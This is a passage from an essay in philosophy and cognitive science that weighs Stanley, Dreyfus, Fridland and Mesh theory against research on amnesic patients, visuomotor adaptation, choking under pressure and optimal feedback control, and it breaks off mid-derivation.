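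*Normatively guided embodied agency* (2026), a conference paper with a similar emphasis on standards of performance, tries to supply a mechanism. It proposes that a sprinter's motor system encodes expectations about the best stride length, force and timing, and that departures from these expectations produce error signals that drive corrections. This is more specific than robustness. But a system can detect departures from its expectations even when those expectations are wrong, so the proposal still needs to explain how the best stride comes to be the expected one, and how the expectation changes when the sprinter decides to save her strength. The paper also claims that athletes absorb norms of fairness into the same embodied systems, but it is hard to see how unfairness could register as the same kind of error as a wrong stride length. And it misdescribes Fridland as an intellectualist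 for whom conceptual representations of rules guide skill. By 2021 she argued that the plans guiding skilled action are perceptual and motor, not linguistic.

### Explaining adjustments or classifying them

Pacherie and Mylopoulos raise a version of the same complaint against Fridland's division, that she does not say how selective attention produces the right motor routine or what guides attention. They think an answer has to describe the representations that connect a plan with a movement.

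The plan can explain on its own which stroke a player chooses, but not how well he hits it. In their example, Nadal intends to play aggressively from the back of the court. If he could play either a drop shot or a deep backhand down the line, this intention makes the backhand more likely. But suppose that two players have the same plan, look at the same cues and meet the same low ball, and one of them hits it into the net. Fridland would say that they differ in motor control. Since she defines motor control as whatever accounts for such adjustments to a stroke, this doesn't explain what produced the difference.

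Fridland's account still improves on Stanley's appeal to motor acuity. On her view, motor control has to change with the plan, so two players who meet the same ball with different aims should correct their strokes differently, and researchers can test whether people do.

The classification is also useful in coaching. When a player hits the ball into the net, the coach can ask whether the player chose the wrong shot, looked in the wrong place or handled the racket badly, and would set a different exercise for each fault. If the player handled the racket badly, the coach would still want to know how seeing a low ball and planning to attack the backhand together set the angle of the player's wrist.

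## Whether skilled movement requires knowledge of facts

Stanley's account is most convincing for cases like a tennis player choosing a shot because of something she knows. But some philosophers think that people can learn a skilled movement without retaining any facts about it. Their main evidence is a patient known as H.M. Surgeons removed part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy, and from then on he forgot new events almost as soon as they happened.

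In a study published in 1962, the psychologist Brenda Milner had H.M. trace the outline of a star with a pencil while he watched in a mirror, with his arm hidden from direct view. The mirror reverses one direction of movement, so ordinary drawing habits send the pencil the wrong way. H.M. improved over three days, but Stanley and Krakauer report that on each day he had no memory of the task and it did not even feel familiar.

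Many neuroscientists concluded that motor skill depends on procedural memory, which H.M. still had, and not on declarative memory, the system for facts and events. Philosophers including Charles Wallis, Michael Devitt and Ephraim Glick then used this research against Stanley. De Brigard (2019) reconstructs their argument in *Know-how, intellectualism, and memory systems*. They hold that knowledge-how depends only on procedural memory and knowledge-that only on declarative memory. They conclude that if one system can work without the other, knowledge-how cannot be a kind of knowledge-that.

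H.M. did less well than this argument suggests. In *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning*, McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues (2022) point out that he was markedly worse than comparable healthy people at every motor task except simple finger tapping. He generally learned slowly and erratically, and levelled off at a lower standard.

### Instructions every day

Stanley and Krakauer reply that H.M. did have the relevant knowledge while he was drawing. The experimenter told him what to do each time, and he used the instructions, though he later forgot doing so. A skilled tennis player, they remark, does not need to be told repeatedly during a match what a racket is or what the point of the game is.

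So H.M. did have knowledge when he drew. But the instructions do not explain why he improved, since he had them on the first day as well as on the third. He retained something he had learned from one day to the next, and it was not a fact he could recall. Stanley and Krakauer can attribute the improvement to motor acuity.

Stanley and Krakauer find further support in a study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, *Dissociating the memory systems mediating complex tool knowledge and skills* (2010). The tools were new, and nobody could work out their purpose by looking at them or by mechanical reasoning, so someone had to explain it. One person had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the temporal lobe that is important for forming new memories. This person's movements with the tools improved normally over days of practice, but memory for what the tools were like and how to grasp them was severely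 impaired. Stanley and Krakauer write of "patients", but the pattern comes from this one person. They stress that the improvement came only with fresh instructions every day.

Roy and Park count only the improving movements as motor skill. Stanley and Krakauer call this conclusion bizarre, since using a tool is a standard example of a motor skill. This part of the disagreement is about the word "skill", so no experiment on amnesia will settle it. In a 2014 dissertation, Roy found that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, remembered tools and how to grasp them as well as healthy people did. Someone whose movements improve normally can therefore fail to remember how to grasp a tool, while people who have trouble moving can still remember.

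### The amateur pilot

McDougle and colleagues tested another amnesic patient, L.S.J., who had lost almost all of her hippocampus on both sides to viral encephalitis. At 65, she did reaching tasks while holding a robotic arm, and they compared her with ten healthy people of similar age. In a pilot test, she had to move a small circle on a screen to a larger one, but struggled to remember this goal. Because L.S.J. had been a keen amateur pilot, the researchers replaced the circles with an aeroplane and a runway, and she then had no trouble remembering what to do.

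In one task, the aeroplane moved as a mirror image of L.S.J.'s hand. Over three days and 900 mirrored reaches, she reduced her error by about 23 degrees, and the healthy group reduced theirs by about 27. But when the researchers turned off the mirror effect, she kept making the reversed movements, while the healthy participants easily returned to normal.

She had similar trouble when the aeroplane landed 45 degrees away from the direction she had moved her hand. She learned to compensate as well as the others did, but largely kept compensating after the rotation ended. In a follow-up, the researchers showed her each result one second late, a delay that weakens the automatic recalibration of movement but not deliberate strategies. Her learning became sporadic and short-lived, so she had probably been relying mainly on recalibration. In a third task, the robot pushed her hand sideways as she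 moved, and she learned to resist the push about as well as anyone.

The fourth task was to steer a helicopter across a grid by pressing keys. L.S.J. performed normally when the keys matched the directions of movement, so that the left-hand key moved the helicopter left. When three keys had arbitrary effects, she reached the goal once in 33 attempts and gave up. With six such keys she never reached it, although the route was the same every time.

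These results suggest that amnesia mainly damages the choice of what to do. L.S.J. could recalibrate a familiar reaching movement, but she could not learn which key did what and had trouble changing back when the situation changed. Stanley and Krakauer divide skill in roughly this way. But L.S.J. is only one patient, her brain damage extends beyond the areas for memory, and the healthy group did the helicopter task online rather than in the laboratory.

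L.S.J. can also still write and play the violin, which she had practised extensively before her illness. Stanley could say that she has kept the knowledge these skills require, as she kept what she knew about aeroplanes, while Dreyfus could say that a practised violinist no longer needs that knowledge. Experiments on learning something new cannot show which explanation is right.

### Strategy in mirror-reversed movement

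Healthy people rely heavily on deliberate strategy in the kind of task that made H.M. famous. In Wilterson and Taylor's *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021), 12 people reached for targets for an hour a day on five days. They could not see their hand, and a cursor showed its movement in mirror image. Before each reach, they indicated their explicit strategy by tapping where they intended to aim. The researchers attributed any difference between the aim and the hand's direction to implicit adaptation, a change in movement that the person neither intends nor notices.

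Participants had to move the hand 45 degrees away from the target to hit it. On the last day they aimed 43.6 degrees away on average. Implicit adaptation added 2.2 degrees, which was not reliably different from zero.

Adaptation is badly suited to this task. If the cursor lands too far to the left, the motor system shifts the next movement to the right, as it would without a mirror. The mirror reverses that shift, so the cursor lands even further to the left.

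In *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024) attribute over 90 per cent of mirror-reversal learning to explicit strategy. They suggest that H.M. may have used strategies within each session and forgotten them afterwards. Their review is not independent confirmation, because the figure relies on Wilterson and Taylor's data, and Taylor, McDougle and Krakauer co-wrote the review. The averages also obscure large individual differences. Implicit adaptation pushed the hand about 15 degrees one way in some participants and about 15 degrees the other way in others.

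The suggestion about H.M. plausibly explains his progress within a day. But he also kept some of his improvement overnight, as L.S.J. did from her first day to her second, and a forgotten strategy can't easily explain that. He may have retained a memory of movement that depends on the cerebellum. Burrows, in *Cerebellum Plays Crucial Role in Skill Retention and Memory*, reports research on the idea that the cerebellum does for such memories what the temporal lobe does for memories of facts. McDougle and colleagues note that epilepsy drugs had probably affected H.M.'s cerebellum, so some of his difficulty may not have come from missing knowledge.

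Practice also changed how people used their strategies. Wilterson and Taylor's participants took about 1.4 seconds to report an aim at the start and 0.7 seconds at the end. The researchers suspect that people stopped working out the direction and began retrieving a stored response to each target. Tsay and colleagues add that people may become unable to describe a strategy once it is fully stored in long-term memory. Stanley and Dreyfus could each cite this change in support of his own account of expertise.

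Dreyfus agrees that learners begin with rules, so the importance of strategy in the first five days does not count against him. Stanley and Krakauer unfairly say that his view makes an expert tennis player's relation to tennis like H.M.'s relation to mirror drawing. Dreyfus's expert draws on years of experience, which H.M. could hardly have built up.

### What the memory research leaves open

De Brigard argues that the research on memory supports neither Stanley nor his critics, because the scientists' distinction between declarative and procedural memory does not match the philosophers' distinction between knowledge-that and knowledge-how. The link between the hippocampus and conscious memory is also less clear-cut than it once seemed. The preprint *The human hippocampus is involved in implicit motor learning* reports that the left hippocampus was active as participants learned a task designed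 to involve only implicit learning. L.S.J.'s failures might therefore reflect more than an inability to retain facts.

Stanley's own argument about the boxer makes the evidence harder to interpret. If people can know facts that they cannot describe, then what H.M. retained overnight might have been knowledge, and so might the implicit part of what healthy people learn. So Stanley and Krakauer cannot treat a person's failure to report something as proof that she doesn't know it. A better test is a case in which a person's movements change in a way that conflicts with what she knows and is trying to do.

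### Adapting away from the target

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, created such a case. Eighteen people, in two groups, turned the wrist to move a cursor from the centre of a screen towards one of eight targets, spaced 45 degrees apart in a circle. After the participants had practised normally, the experimenters rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise. Once one group had made two large errors, the experimenters explained exactly what had happened and told them, "You can counter the error by aiming for the neighboring clockwise target".

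Suppose the target was at twelve o'clock. Participants had to aim at half past one so that the rotation would bring the cursor back to twelve. Their errors fell almost to zero at once. But as they went on, the cursor drifted from twelve towards half past one.

Mazzoni and Krakauer show the drift in a graph without stating its size, but two later measurements indicate how far people had adapted. When participants dropped the strategy and aimed straight at the target, with the rotation still on, they missed by 19 degrees on average instead of 45. When the experimenters then removed the rotation and told them so, their movements were at first still off by 18.5 degrees.

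The other group faced the same rotation with no strategy. The two groups adapted at about the same rate over the first 24 movements, so knowing exactly how to cancel the rotation did not slow adaptation. The group without a strategy eventually learned 70 per cent of the rotation, against 42.3 per cent for the strategy group. A remaining error of 19 degrees would put the strategy group's figure nearer 58 per cent, so one of the numbers may be wrong, but either would mean substantial adaptation. Aiming at the neighbouring target when there was no rotation had no lasting effect, so the strategy alone did not cause the drift.

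Mazzoni and Krakauer attribute the drift to a mismatch between where the motor system predicts the cursor will go and where it goes. The motor system plans a movement towards half past one and predicts that the cursor will go there. The cursor goes to twelve, which is what the person wants but not what the motor system predicted. To reduce the mismatch, the motor system turns later movements a little further clockwise, which takes the cursor off the target.

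The participants knew about the rotation, knew how to cancel it and wanted the cursor to land at twelve. Yet their movements changed so that it landed closer and closer to the neighbouring target. All said afterwards that they had been frustrated, but none had noticed this drift. Stanley could not say that they had gained unspoken knowledge of how to hit the target at twelve, because knowledge has to be true and the new way of moving missed the target. He might say that they had learned how to get the cursor to half past one, but then this knowledge would be guiding them away from where they meant the cursor to go.

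Stanley and Krakauer do not count such adaptation as acquiring a skill, so they can accept the result. But they then need something other than knowledge to explain how practice adjusts the details of a movement.

However, the adaptation depended partly on what people intended. It brought the cursor closer to where they were deliberately aiming, and they aimed there only because of what they had been told. Their intention to aim at half past one therefore set the standard for the adjustments, even though the adjustments defeated their further intention to reach twelve. Mazzoni and Krakauer's claim that adaptation is independent of strategy also now looks too strong. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* presents evidence that strategy and adaptation compete because the same errors drive both. If so, a good strategy could indirectly reduce adaptation by leaving less error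 to correct.

People can also allow for adaptation when they are free to change their aim. In another of Wilterson and Taylor's experiments, 12 people practised with a cursor rotated by 45 degrees. By the fifth day they aimed about 31 degrees away from the target and adaptation added about 14 more, so they hit it almost exactly. Similarly, a golfer who knows that her shots curve to the right can aim left without understanding why they curve.

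Two of these participants reported aiming at or near the target by the end, as if adaptation alone were correcting for the rotation. One of them told the researchers afterwards that the rotation seemed to have been removed. If the reports were accurate, that person's hand was going 45 degrees to one side of the target, and the person did not know that it needed to. This would be a good example of successful adjustment without knowledge. But when the researchers later asked everyone to reach straight for the target without feedback, nobody's hand went the full 45 degrees to the side, so the reports may have been unreliable.

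### Separating knowledge from precision

This research supports Stanley's claim that people need knowledge to select and learn actions. Someone who uses a strange tool or steers with unfamiliar keys has to find out what to do, and a patient who cannot retain this needs repeated instructions or fails. The research does not show that people use knowledge to make the fine adjustments, and Mazzoni and Krakauer's result counts against this for at least one kind of adjustment. Their result concerns changes from one movement to the next, since the cursor froze a tenth of a second after each movement began and participants were told not to correct their path. Corrections within a movement and the slower learning behind motor acuity need separate evidence.

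An experiment on precision would have to vary knowledge and practice separately. People could steer a cursor through a narrow curved channel at a fixed speed, going clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the colour of a signal. One group would study the rule and the ideal path until they could state the rule and draw the path correctly, but would not practise the movement. Another group, including some people with amnesia, would practise for five days with the rule always on the screen. The researchers would count how often each person went the wrong way and measure how widely their movements scattered around the ideal path when they went the right way. If knowledge affects which action people choose but not how precisely they perform it, studying should almost eliminate errors of direction and leave the scatter as wide as a beginner's. Hiding the rule from the amnesic patients after five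 days should bring back their errors of direction without widening their scatter again.

Stanley could still say that practice had given people finer knowledge of how to move. To test this, the researchers could ask participants after each attempt which side of the path they had strayed to. People would often answer wrongly when the error was small. If their next movement corrected the real error anyway, the correction would not depend on what they believed about it. If their corrections followed their answers, even the wrong ones, Stanley would have evidence that people's beliefs shape the fine details of their movements.

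## Whether thinking and attention help or harm expert performance

Dreyfus predicted that an expert who starts to reflect on a performance while giving it will do worse. In a 2012 essay, quoted in *Choking RECtified* (Hutto and Sánchez-García, 2014), he added that such a person may lose the skill altogether. No such prediction follows from Stanley's account.

Dreyfus's main example is Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees who became unable to make the short, easy throw to first base. In 2007 Dreyfus pointed out that Knoblauch could still field a hard-hit ball and throw it at once, but went wrong when the ball came gently and he had time to think. Dreyfus concluded that Knoblauch had begun to attend to the mechanics of throwing and could not go back to simply throwing.

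The pattern fits this explanation, but also others. A player whose throws have started to go astray has good reason to think about them, so the thinking may have been an effect of the trouble as well as a cause. Bermúdez, in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, notes that the problem affects players who start a play, such as pitchers, but not those who respond to one, such as batters. Pitchers have more time than batters to think, but also more time to worry and feel watched.

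Dreyfus also appealed to fast chess. A master can play very well at five to ten seconds a move, which leaves almost no time to compare alternatives. In *Mind Over Machine*, he and his brother describe a test in which the international master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

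This shows that a master can find good moves with little calculation, but not that calculating would make the moves worse. Masters who have hours for a game use the time. In 2011 Barbara Montero and C. D. A. Evans accepted that Dreyfus allows for calculation in chess but argued that even the quick, intuitive part of play is wholly rational. On such a view, a master who sees at a glance that a move is bad sees it as bad for a reason, perhaps because it exposes the king. Dreyfus could reply that the master supplies the reason afterwards, and the speed of play does not settle who is right.

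Intuition can also mislead. Toner, Montero and Moran (2015), in *The perils of automaticity*, describe an experiment in which chess experts looked for the quickest checkmate. The positions contained a familiar solution in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were still looking for a better one, but their eyes stayed on the parts of the board relevant to the solution they already had. So habit can hinder experts, and deciding to think again may not be enough to overcome it.

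### Putting and dribbling with attention elsewhere

In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Beilock, Carr and colleagues tested 21 students who had played golf for a high-school team for at least two years or had a handicap below eight. The students putted on an indoor green from 1.2 to 1.5 metres away, trying to make the ball stop on a square of tape. After 20 practice putts, each golfer made 20 putts while listening to a series of tones and saying "tone" whenever a particular one sounded. Each also made 20 while attending to the swing and saying "stop" exactly when the club head came to rest. Some golfers did the tone task first and others the swing task.

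On average, the ball stopped 15.1 centimetres from the target in practice, 13.7 with the tones, and 19.4 when the golfers attended to the swing. The harm from attending to the swing was large by the usual standards of psychology. The small improvement with the tones could have been chance, or the golfers may have warmed up, since practice always came first.

In a second experiment, experienced right-footed footballers and novices dribbled a ball through a slalom course. With the right foot, the experienced players did better when a second task distracted them than when they attended to the steps of dribbling. With the left foot, they did better when they attended to the steps, as did the novices with either foot. The left-foot result is especially useful because the same people, with the same general knowledge of football, benefited from attention with one foot but not the other. Whether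 attention helps seems to depend on how well practised the particular movement is.

Beilock and colleagues explain this by how practice changes a movement. A beginner holds its steps separately in working memory, the limited store of information a person is using at the moment, and attends to them one by one. Practice joins the steps into a unit that runs without such attention. Richard Masters proposed that attending to the steps breaks the unit up again, so the performer has to start each step separately. This slows the movement and adds a chance of error at every transition between steps.

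Beilock and Carr had connected this idea with pressure a year earlier. Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure* describes how they gave golf lessons to 54 people in three groups. One group trained normally, another repeated a certain word whenever they heard it in a recording, and the third trained in front of a video camera. When Beilock tested them under pressure, only the camera group putted as well as before. She took this to mean that pressure harms performance by making people too self-conscious. But the camera group had also trained in the conditions most like the test, and may simply have got used to being watched. The participants were also learners, so the result is weak evidence about professionals.

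### What the golfers had to attend to

Golfers do not normally announce the end of their follow-through, and nothing they notice then can improve the putt, because the ball has already gone. They always had to say "stop" at the end of the swing, whereas the target tone in the other task often sounded when they were not swinging. The tone came about once every eight seconds, and a putt took about ten, including the time for lining it up. Some of the harm may therefore have come from preparing to speak on cue during the stroke, rather than from attending to the movement.

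That cannot be the whole explanation, however. Bermúdez cites a 2008 study by Flegal and Anderson in which skilled golfers who had just described their technique needed twice as many attempts to sink a putt as golfers who had done something unrelated, even though neither group had to speak while putting.

Montero objects that none of Beilock's golfers was an expert. She counts people as experts only if they have practised thoughtfully almost every day for about ten years and still do. By that standard the golfers were good amateurs, and professionals might be better at watching their own movements without disturbing them. This could be true, but the objection would be stronger with evidence that professionals escape the effect. Without it, anyone could protect the claim that experts benefit from attention by raising the standard for expertise.

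The ease of the task seems to me a more serious limitation than the golfers' level of skill, because a short putt on a flat carpet hardly varies.

Once a golfer has a feel for the pace of an artificial green, there is little left to adjust. On a real green, the slope, grass and distance change from one putt to the next, and a golfer who paid no attention to them would miss.

### Pressure as distraction

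Psychologists also disagree about why people choke, or perform below their skill level when the stakes are high. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) contrast explicit-monitoring theories, on which pressure makes performers attend to steps that normally run automatically, with distraction theories, on which pressure draws their attention away from the task. *Choking Under Pressure*, an essay on the Brains blog, points out that distraction theory conflicts with the idea that experts do best without thinking. If worry harms a performance by taking up working memory, the performer must have been using working memory to perform.

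Both theories may be right about different cases. Bermúdez reports that DeCaro and colleagues found that being watched tended to harm tasks that rely little on working memory, whereas high stakes tended to harm tasks that rely on it heavily. A World Cup player faces both kinds of pressure. Knoblauch's trouble with easy throws looks like a case of monitoring, but it does not represent every failure under pressure.

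Athletes' own reports also fit badly with advice to stop thinking. In studies that Bermúdez cites, athletes said they coped with pressure mostly by concentrating harder on the task and making more effort. These reports do not prove that concentration works, since people may try harder when things are going badly.

### Experts who go on thinking

John Toner and Aidan Moran use the term "continuous improvement" for the way some experts keep getting better. Toner gives the example of the golfer Padraig Harrington, who said he consciously worked on his technique throughout his career. In training, an athlete may compare how a movement feels with what a coach has told her about the correct position. Coaches also use drills that contrast the correct movement with the faulty one to teach her to feel the difference.

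Dreyfus could accept all this, because it concerns training rather than performance. Harrington himself said that he made the putt that won him the 2007 Open Championship without conscious effort. To challenge Dreyfus, his critics need examples of thinking that helps during performance. Toner, Montero and Moran, in *Considering the role of cognitive control in expert performance*, point to the short cue words that athletes use while moving, much like the reminders Montero gave herself as a dancer. Athletes can use these words without taking time to reason, but doing so still involves thought.

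Sutton and Bicknell (2020), in *Embodied Experience in the Cognitive Ecologies of Skilled Performance*, add evidence from athletes' reports immediately after playing. Across several sports, experts report more planning, more prediction and more thought about relevant options than less skilled players do. One research group compared cricketers' reports with separate measures of how well they had anticipated and batted. The experts were better at using context, such as the state of the game. These methods are more trustworthy than asking a star player years later what she was thinking, but they mostly show thought about what to do rather than how to move the bat.

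Research on cricket has also restored some confidence in experts' reports. The well-known finding that batsmen do not keep their eyes on the ball came from a study of three players, only one of them a professional. Bermúdez describes a later study, by David Mann and colleagues, that compared some of the world's best batsmen with good club players. The best batsmen turned their heads with the ball throughout its flight. Their eyes jumped ahead to where it would bounce and then to where it would meet the bat, so they were usually looking at it when they hit it. "Keep your eye on the ball" therefore describes what the best players do more accurately than the earlier study suggested, although it leaves out the two jumps. This helps Stanley a little, because these players are less mistaken about where to look than they seemed.

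### Keeping the right intention in mind

The philosopher David Papineau tries to accommodate both sides. He distinguishes a basic action, which a person can simply decide to do, from its components, which practice has made automatic. A learner has to decide to keep the handlebars straight, but an experienced cyclist just decides to ride. Papineau holds that an expert in competition must keep her mind on the basic action, such as returning the serve, and off components such as her grip on the racket. He uses "the yips" for failures that come from attending to components, as Knoblauch's did, and "choking" for failures that come from losing focus on the basic action, as when a player is thinking about the trophy.

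This explains Beilock's result well, because the end of the follow-through is a component of a putt. It explains less easily why a dancer is helped by reminding herself to keep an arm up, since the position of her arm is also a component of what she is doing. Papineau could say that raising the arm has become part of what she intends. But unless he can say beforehand what belongs to the intention, any helpful thought will count as being about the action and any harmful one as being about a component.

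Bermúdez goes further than Papineau and argues that all skilled action requires reflection. By reflection he means using working memory to keep a goal active, which need not involve words or propositions. In his example, he is playing football against his friend Lucho, who has just scored. He could chat to Lucho, punch him, pet a passing dog or lie down on the grass. Dreyfus says that the situation draws the right response out of an expert, but this situation invites many responses that have nothing to do with football. Bermúdez argues that the game stands out from the other options only because he keeps the goal of playing in mind. When a goal fades, people make slips, such as setting out for the candy store and driving home instead.

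The argument exposes a gap in Dreyfus's account. He can say that a player absorbed in a game does not feel drawn to the dog, but the player's involvement in the game then serves as a goal. *The perils of automaticity* describes an experiment that shows how strongly something held in mind can direct attention. Basketball players keeping one teammate in working memory tended to choose to pass to players who resembled that teammate, even when another was unguarded. Toner and his co-authors blame automaticity for this, but the bias began with something the players were deliberately keeping in mind.

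Bermúdez's claim that keeping the goal active takes continuous effort is less convincing. Beilock's golfers putted as accurately while listening for tones as they had in practice, and Kaplan played good chess while adding numbers. If keeping the goal active took continuous effort, these second tasks should have interfered with it. Bermúdez could answer that keeping the goal of sinking a putt active takes very little effort in a quiet room. That is plausible, but it implies that distracting situations require the effort, rather than skill in general.

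### Mesh and the mountain bikers

Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed in 2016 that thinking and automatic processes work together even at the highest levels of skill. According to their theory, called Mesh, practice reduces but does not eliminate a performer's need for cognitive control, which is flexible and goal-directed and includes planning, directing attention and switching between goals. Cognitive control deals mainly with strategy and the situation, while automatic processes mainly carry out the action.

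Suppose a tennis player plans to stay at the back of the court, but sees her opponent doing the same and decides to come to the net. On the way she keeps track of where he is, what he is likely to do and how the ball is coming. Christensen and his colleagues call this situation awareness, and they think it prepares her motor system for the kind of volley she needs. Automatic processes then adjust the volley's force and direction. As Pacherie and Mylopoulos explain, Mesh also includes an "action gist", a representation of the goal that specifies a way of performing the action but not every movement.

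Mesh implies that experts need to think most when conditions are difficult, even if the difficulty is familiar. After an earlier field study of expert mountain bikers, Christensen and his colleagues proposed that riders represent causal relations, such as how braking affects the bike, and are partly aware of doing so. In *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, Christensen and Bicknell (2022) then studied a less skilled rider, Christensen himself, who had ridden mountain bikes for several years but still had a beginner's technique. Bicknell, who is highly experienced, taught him to ride differently on rocky slopes and over logs. Christensen also changed bikes during the study.

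Christensen adapted faster than we would expect if skill were only a set of slowly acquired routines. Christensen and Bicknell argue that the changes were too large for automatic adjustment, and too complex and quick for the slow reasoning that psychologists usually mean by cognition. Christensen kept evaluating his plan as he rode, and sometimes changed or abandoned it partway through.

The study gives a good idea of what thinking while moving could be like, but it is weak evidence. It follows one rider, who helped to develop the theory, and does not compare that rider with someone who rode the same trail while distracted. The rider was also a learner, and Dreyfus agrees that learners think, so the studies of experts matter more for him.

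Pacherie and Mylopoulos add that experts must know when to think, an ability they call metacontrol. Rafael Nadal can reuse a strategy that has always beaten a particular opponent, but he should think harder about a new opponent. In an experiment they cite, people relied more on planning when the rewards for a good choice were higher, which suggests that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. They also suggest that a performer notices when a movement is going less smoothly than expected and can then intervene.

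Metacontrol could explain why attention helps the footballer's left foot and harms the right. But choosing to intervene can be a mistake. People have most reason to take control when the stakes are highest, which is also when they choke. Knoblauch may have got into trouble because he noticed his throws going wrong and took control, as Pacherie and Mylopoulos would expect a sensible expert to do.

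Thoughts can help an expert even when the expert does not control them. Dayer and Jennings (2021), in *Attention in Skilled Behavior*, describe a practised knitter whose mind wanders while she makes a hat for a friend. She remembers that the friend likes stripes and changes the pattern. The same lapse of attention might ruin a beginner's row.

### Two objections from the side of the body

Gallagher and Varga (2020), in *Meshed Architecture of Performance as a Model of Situated Cognition*, accept that experts are not mindless, but they think Mesh puts too much of the intelligence at the top because it treats bodily processes as automatic and therefore in need of guidance from above. They argue that these processes already adapt to the situation and to the person's intentions, which they call intrinsic control. Borrowing a comparison from Simon Høffding and Glenda Satne, they liken Mesh to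 a hybrid car, which has two separate sources of power, and skill to an okapi, which looks like a mixture of zebra and giraffe but is a single animal.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Christensen and his colleagues treat automaticity as a matter of degree and say that thinking often influences movement directly. But it does identify a part of Mesh that needs more detail. Gallagher and Varga also broaden the theory to include emotion, other people and the surroundings. In a string quartet, for example, the sound of the other players and the feel of the hall affect how a musician plays without her reasoning about them. But they do not explain how bodily processes come to fit an intention, because saying that the processes are attuned to it only restates Fridland's question.

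Hutto and Sánchez-García defend the more radical view that basic skill involves no mental representations. They agree with Dreyfus that performers choke when they interfere with a practised response, but they reject his account of learning. Children do not learn to grasp things by following rules, and adults need not learn sports that way. In one study they cite, people learned to throw a basketball either from instructions about the mechanics or by imagining putting cookies into a jar on a high shelf. Pressure did less harm to the throws of those who had learned with the image. Learners who never pick up detailed rules have none to fall back on when they are nervous.

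Hutto and Sánchez-García also suggest that experts attend to "attentional anchors", points in the relation between body and surroundings around which a movement can organise itself. The skateboarder Rodney Mullen says he concentrates on where his eye and back shoulder are when he sees the edge of a table, and lets the rest take care of itself. The idea of attentional anchors describes helpful attention better than a simple choice between watching oneself and not watching. But it does not show that Mullen represents nothing. Hutto and Sánchez-García accept that an image of a cookie jar also represents something, although they think its purpose is to set up a skill that works without representations.

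### Dreyfus, Stanley and the part left to execution

Research on choking supports Dreyfus less than he supposed. It supports his claim that attending to the steps of an easy, familiar movement can disrupt it, but not his claim that the movement involves no representation. As Hutto and Sánchez-García point out, Beilock explains choking much as Dreyfus does, yet she holds that practised skills depend on stored information, like recipes followed outside awareness. The same results therefore fit a theory that relies on representations.

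Dreyfus's claim that experts normally do not deliberate is harder to defend. He and his brother protected it with the word "normally", but Sutton and Bicknell offer a way to decide in advance what is normal. They count as normal any conditions that an expert should expect and prepare for, even rare ones. For a professional athlete, these include bad weather, fatigue, a hostile crowd and an unfamiliar opponent. If experts think more in such conditions and perform better for it, Dreyfus cannot dismiss the thinking as a response to breakdown. He could still call much of it absorbed, since a player who watches her opponent closely need not be thinking about herself.

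The evidence about training and planning gives Stanley some support, because experts plainly use facts about technique, opponents and the state of the game when they train and plan. But keeping a goal in mind or paying attention need not involve knowing a fact. Bermúdez also raises a problem about memory. In another of Beilock's studies, experienced golfers described a typical putt in more detail than novices did, but gave the shortest descriptions of the putt they had just made. Stanley could reply that they know how they putted only as "like this", but Bermúdez asks why they can then describe putting in general without such gestures. A better reply is that the golfers may have used knowledge during the putt and not stored it afterwards. The study cannot rule this out, but it doesn't support it either.

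Mesh answers more of Fridland's objection than Stanley or Dreyfus does, because it lets the performer's thinking influence the timing or force of a movement. But it still leaves the last adjustments to automatic processes, so the two players who meet the same low ball with the same plan are as hard to tell apart under Mesh as under Fridland's own division.

Christensen's own riding shows how much execution can matter. He understood an important technique and believed he was using it, but Bicknell had to tell him that he was not. They conclude that he had not properly connected his abstract idea of the technique with the representations that controlled his movements. Mesh says that skilled riders have this connection, but does not explain how an idea of a technique comes to change what the arms and legs do.

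## Whether fast automatic corrections can be intelligent

When a tennis player's wrist drops to meet a low ball, she has no time to work out how far it should drop. Fridland thinks an automatic correction like this can still be intelligent. Whether Fridland is right depends partly on how the motor system produces the correction.

### Estimating the position of the hand

The senses are too slow to show where a moving hand is now. If the hand travels at one metre per second and signals about its position take 50 milliseconds to arrive, the hand will have moved five centimetres by then. A system that relied on these signals alone would often correct errors that no longer existed.

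Many scientists think the brain gets round the delay with a forward model, which predicts the results of a command. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* (2018) describes how an estimate of the body's state can combine these predictions with signals from the senses. In outline, it works like this:

1. The motor system sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it.
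2. From the copy and the previous estimate, the forward model predicts where the hand will be and what the senses should signal.
3. When a signal arrives, the system compares it with the prediction for the moment the signal refers to.
4. The estimate then moves part of the way towards the signal, further if the senses are reliable and less far if they are noisy.

Suppose the system predicts that the hand is 20 centimetres along its path, and the signal, corrected for the delay, indicates 22. If the system gives the difference a weight of a quarter, its new estimate is 20.5 centimetres.

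An estimate of the hand's state is a representation, because it can be wrong. *Visually-updated hand state estimates modulate the proprioceptive reflex* (2020) presents evidence that very fast responses depend on this estimate. When vision updated it, the arm's reflex also changed, regardless of what the task required.

### Correcting only the errors that matter

Older theories held that the brain planned a path for the hand and a simpler mechanism then kept the hand on that path. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) starts from a fact that such theories explain badly: people achieve their goals reliably with movements they hardly ever repeat in detail. Someone aiming a pistol, for example, keeps it on the target while the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist all vary, because a change in one joint makes up for a change in another.

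On Todorov and Jordan's theory, the brain uses a control law, a rule for turning the current estimate of the body's state into a command, so it does not have to plan a path. The optimal law for a task is the one with the lowest expected penalty, which normally combines failure at the task with effort. Such a law corrects only deviations that interfere with the task. They call this the minimal intervention principle.

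Suppose two fingers must press with a total force of 10. If they press with 7 and 3, the total is right and the controller does nothing. If they press with 6 and 5, the total is 1 too high. Call this error e, and call the changes in the two forces u₁ and u₂. The cost to minimise is:

(e + u₁ + u₂)² + r(u₁² + u₂²)

The first term is the square of the error left after the correction. The second is the effort of making the correction, and r sets how much effort counts. At the lowest cost, a tiny change in either u₁ or u₂ makes no difference, which gives two equations:

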